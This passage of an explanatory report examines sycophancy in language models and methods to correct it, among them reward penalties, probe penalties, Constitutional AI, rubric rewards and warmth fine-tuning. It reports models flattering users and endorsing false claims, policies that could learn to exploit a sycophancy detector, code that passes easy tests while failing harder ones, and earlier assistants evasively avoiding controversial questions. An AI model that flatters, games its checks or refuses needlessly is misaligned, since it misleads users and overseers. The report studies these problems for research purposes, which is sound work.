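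An audit of one collection of ratings may not apply to another. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of more agreeable responses rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. A developer who used the Chatbot Arena figures to correct HH-RLHF would concentrate on the claims on which a lot depended, where HH-RLHF's margin is smaller.

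Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced data, so nobody knows how well their advice works. Balancing comparisons by length has had mixed results, which is a reason for caution.

### A penalty on agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues doubt that developers can remove raters' bias at the source, and propose correcting the reward instead. They consider all the policies that agree with a user's false claim no more often than the base policy does. Of these, they look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, as measured by KL divergence. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training finds it if the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward:

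corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

A is 1 if the response agrees with the user's claim and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty applies only to prompts in which the claim is false. Its size is:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over its corrections, as in the formula for how training changes a behaviour.

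In the Great Wall example, the penalty is 0.20 at any optimisation strength. This exactly cancels the reward gap, so the policy keeps agreeing 30% of the time instead of rising to 54% at β = 5. The penalty doesn't change the reward differences among corrections, so training still favours the corrections that raters score higher, such as clear ones over clumsy ones.

The right penalty can depend on how hard the developer trains. In the earlier variation where a few corrections are excellent, agreement rises at β = 2 and falls at β = 5. The formula gives a penalty of about 0.12 at β = 2 and none at β = 5.

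This method prevents training from making the model worse, but a model that agreed with a false claim 30% of the time before training will still do so afterward. A developer could lower that rate by choosing a larger penalty. Subtracting 0.61 in the Great Wall example would turn the gap of +0.20 into −0.41, the same as if 60 raters had checked, and agreement would fall to about 5%.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would require a lot of computing power, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, though agreement could still increase on some prompts if it fell on others.

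Either version requires the developer to know which claims are false and which responses agree with them. Agreement can be hard to identify when a response only hints at it or leaves out opposing facts. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that training against it may teach the policy to exploit them. A policy might learn to support a false claim without stating that it is true. Shapira and colleagues have proved that their correction is the smallest one that works, but they have not tried it in training.

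### When the detector punishes warranted agreement

A detector that recognises agreement but not falsehood would also penalise agreement with users who are right. Suppose 100 users each make a claim, and 90 of them are right. The base policy agrees 30% of the time when the user is wrong, as before, and 90% of the time when the user is right. It disputes the remaining correct claims. Raters' votes give agreement 0.20 more reward in both cases. The table shows the outcome of training at β = 5.

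| | Agrees with a false claim | Disputes a true claim | Mistakes per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 54% | 4% | 9 |
| Penalty of 0.61 on agreeing with false claims | 5% | 4% | 4 |
| Penalty of 0.61 on all agreement | 5% | 46% | 42 |

The careless penalty almost eliminates sycophancy but makes the model far less accurate. A developer who tested the model only on false claims would see no difference between the last two rows.

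In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) built a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations and gives each response a sycophancy score. When they trained it only on opinion questions, where every agreeing answer counted as sycophantic, it learned to penalise any agreement, even with a user who said the Earth was round.

They therefore added questions with known answers. In each, a user says whether a film review snippet is positive or negative, and the assistant gives its own answer. An answer counted as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. The researchers also added a set of open questions and a set of comments on poems, for a total of about 400 examples. They trained the probe on 80% of these, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly.

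Papadatos and Freedman then subtracted the score from the reward, giving the score less weight than the original reward. They had a language model comment on 300 poems, generating up to 32 comments for each prompt, and kept the comment with the highest reward. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the comments became more positive when the user liked the poem and when the user disliked it. Choosing from more comments widened this difference under the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, but narrowed it under the corrected reward.

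The test was close to the training, since some of the probe's training data was also comments on poems. It did not involve training a policy, which would have had far more opportunity to exploit the probe's mistakes. It also did not measure whether the corrected reward still favoured agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues' correction for length did not work on agreement with the user, so sycophancy may not always be this easy to isolate.

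In a preliminary experiment with a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, sycophancy fell as the number of comments grew, even without the penalty. The penalty made it fall faster. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may not have learned the preference, either because it was too small or because its training comparisons came from a language model rather than people.

### Written principles in place of raters

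One reason for hope in AI feedback is that a language model applying a written standard has no pride invested in the user's claim. Developers can also change the standard in an afternoon, whereas new human ratings take months to collect.

*Constitutional AI* used about ten written principles to train a model to be harmless. In the first stage, the model replied to a harmful request, criticised its reply according to one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies. That model then wrote pairs of responses, and an AI judge chose the better one according to a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons for harmlessness in the reward model's training data.

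Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human judgements of harm. Anthropic's earlier raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the earlier assistant learned to avoid controversial questions in general. The new one explained its objections instead. This is good evidence that changing the standard can undo a habit learned from ratings.

It is weaker evidence about agreement with users, because people still judged helpfulness and any preference for agreement in their ratings would have remained. The researchers also chose their principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way. Ten principles are easier to read than tens of thousands of comparisons, but people still have to notice what the principles leave out.

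Removing human raters doesn't necessarily remove sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues say their theory supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models, but OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during preference training that used no human raters.

### Rubrics as rewards

A general principle such as "be accurate" leaves the AI judge to decide what accuracy requires in each case. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the judge a separate checklist for every prompt. A language model wrote each checklist, usually with a reference answer to work from. Another model then marked responses against it. In one version of the method, the reward was the weighted share of items that a response satisfied:

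reward = sum of the weights of satisfied items / sum of all weights

Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and items about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. In the other version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one score from 1 to 10.

A rubric for the Great Wall prompt might have an essential item for saying that the wall is not visible from the Moon, an important one for giving the user a usable opening, and an optional one for a friendly tone. With these items weighted by importance, a friendly correction that offers no opening would score 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. A friendly reply that endorses the false opening would score 0.50 if the judge counted the opening as usable. Without the essential item, the false reply would score much higher than the correction. The rubric rewards accuracy only if its writer knows the relevant fact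 and thinks to include it.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The table shows the model's HealthBench scores under different rewards. In every row, the judge gave each response one overall score from 1 to 10, the scoring method that worked best with rubrics.

| What the AI judge used | HealthBench score |
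|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Evidently, specific questions and the right answer each helped the judge. Using the same list of general criteria for every prompt worked less well than using a separate rubric for each. In a further test, removing the rubric items about avoiding mistakes didn't change the score, perhaps because the language model that wrote them couldn't predict which mistakes the policy would make.

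The last result matters for sycophancy because endorsing a false claim is the kind of mistake such an item would have to describe in advance. One of the paper's examples shows how a user's error can end up in the rubric. A chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The rubric rewards an explanation of how immulcifiers work and has no item for questioning the word. Another item in the same rubric does penalise a different error that the question invites, which is applying a constant for ionic compounds to boric acid.

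The experiments covered only medicine and science. They show that rubrics can improve answers to expert questions, but they did not measure sycophancy, so they do not show whether models trained this way disagree with users when they should.

### How a rubric can reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics could make a model more sycophantic. They started with about 3,600 values that a model might express in conversation, such as empathy, and searched for those most likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic responses. They chose 20 and asked a language model to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy.

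Some of the rubrics for pleasant qualities favoured agreement with the user. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also had a second rubric that emphasised its opposite.

They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on each rubric using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately with an average of 39.88% of test messages, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites. The model trained on the value had the higher rate in all 20 pairs. The average gap grew steadily from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points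 at the end of training. The largest gap was 5.98 points, for supportiveness.

When the judge had no particular value to promote, the resulting model agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the chosen values raised sycophancy by about two percentage points and their opposites lowered it by about one. The rubrics therefore made only a modest difference to a problem that already existed.

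The researchers selected the values to show the effect, and used one small model and one training method. When they tested 20 values chosen at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. The experiment can't show how often developers make this mistake, but it is evidence that a written rubric can bring back the pressure to agree without any human raters, and that more training strengthens that pressure.

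A developer can at least read a rubric before using it, and could easily spot and remove the phrase about avoiding corrections. Finding the same preference spread across thousands of human votes would take an audit.

### Warmth without ratings

A request for warmth may be harder to make safe, because it doesn't mention agreement. The leaked instructions for rating ChatGPT asked for replies that were "appropriately warm". For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

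In the main test, the warmer models' error rate was higher than the originals' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was about 7.4 points. The difference was 11 points when users suggested a wrong answer and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. Warmth made the models more likely to follow a user's mistake, but most of the added errors did not depend on the user's suggestion.

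Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same responses. Those models did about as well as they had before fine-tuning, or better. Warm responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to about 7.0 points. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

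Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their results aren't direct evidence about raters. But they show that a model can become less accurate when a developer tries to change only its tone, and that standard tests may not detect the loss. The warm models did about as well as before on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest model's score on one test.

The cold versions may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, and the researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect. They suggest training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, though neither has been shown to work. In the Great Wall example, a rubric could cover both warmth and accuracy by rewarding a reply that corrects the user and then helps write a better opening.

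### What a program can check

Replacing a rating with a program's check removes the pressure toward warmth and agreement, because the program doesn't reward either. But a program can usually check only part of what makes an answer good. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a check is a rubric with a single item.

| Task | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | Whether the final answer matches the known one | Whether the reasoning is sound |
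| Computer program | Whether it passes the tests | How it behaves in cases nobody tested |
| Answer with sources | Whether the links work and the quotations are real | Whether the sources support the claim |
| Product recommendation | Whether the features match a database | Whether the product suits the customer |
| Advice about a quarrel | Very little | Whether the advice is fair and wise |

Replacing ratings with checks works best for the tasks at the top of the table, but even there a model can learn to pass the check without doing the task well. The programs in Wen's experiment passed two easy tests while failing harder ones. More tests reduce this problem, but someone has to write them. A right-or-wrong reward also does nothing to encourage a model to express uncertainty, so some researchers add a reward for calibration.

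The Great Wall question falls between these cases. A program could easily grade a one-word answer of "no", but not a paragraph that corrects the claim, explains it and suggests another opening. Grading that paragraph would require an AI judge that has been given the right answer. Model-written critiques or a debate might help a judge that doesn't have the answer.

Developers could also use questions with checkable answers to train models to resist pressure. They could add a user's suggestion, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to a mathematics problem and reward only the correct answer. Some suggestions need to be right because the model could otherwise earn full marks by rejecting whatever the user proposed, instead of learning to judge the suggestion on its merits.

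It isn't clear how far such training would carry over to advice or opinion. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier attempt in which Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four models on answers that did not depend on the user's view. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research, the area used in training, but did not fall on questions about politics or philosophy.

Developers can combine automatic checks by a program with rubrics for everything else. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports one experiment in which using checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. Rubrics combined with checks still need as much scrutiny as any others, because they cover the tasks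 where agreement is hardest to judge.

### Measuring disagreement as well as agreement

Informal tests suggest that recent models resist false claims better than they resist invitations to flatter. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five ways a journalist tried to make ChatGPT agree. It kept rejecting the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, even when the user claimed to have researched the subject. But when asked to guess the user's intelligence from a short conversation, it answered "clearly above average" and built a detailed case before admitting how little evidence it had.

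Five conversations are too few to show how common either response is, and a test for sycophancy can encourage disagreement. When the journalist proposed leaving a secure job to build an app, ChatGPT advised against quitting yet and suggested testing demand with a cheap prototype. The journalist counted this as resistance but thought dismissing the idea might have been even better. A rater with that preference would give sensible advice a lower score for not being negative enough.

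Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a far larger comparison, of 14 models, and found that rates of inappropriate agreement differed widely. The test messages vary in subject, in stakes, in how open the user seems to disagreement, and in the tactic used to press for agreement, such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. The tactics are the least reliable part. Two AI judges reviewed a sample of 210 messages and agreed that the intended tactic was the main one in only 23.3% of them. The test is therefore better suited to comparing models than to showing which kinds of pressure work.

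The test also doesn't measure how often models challenge valid claims. Its messages contain claims that are invalid, contested or impossible to verify, and none that the researchers labelled as valid. The grader has a category for strongly challenging a valid claim, called inappropriate pushback, but this doesn't count towards the headline rate. A model that challenged every user would score close to zero, as would one that objected only when it should. A low score is good evidence that a model avoids endorsing doubtful claims, but it doesn't show whether the developer made the model needlessly argumentative to achieve this.

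Adding true claims to the test would help tell the two apart. In the earlier example with 100 users, both penalties cut agreement with false claims to 5%, so only the rate of disputing true claims, 4% under one penalty and 46% under the other, shows which model is worth using.
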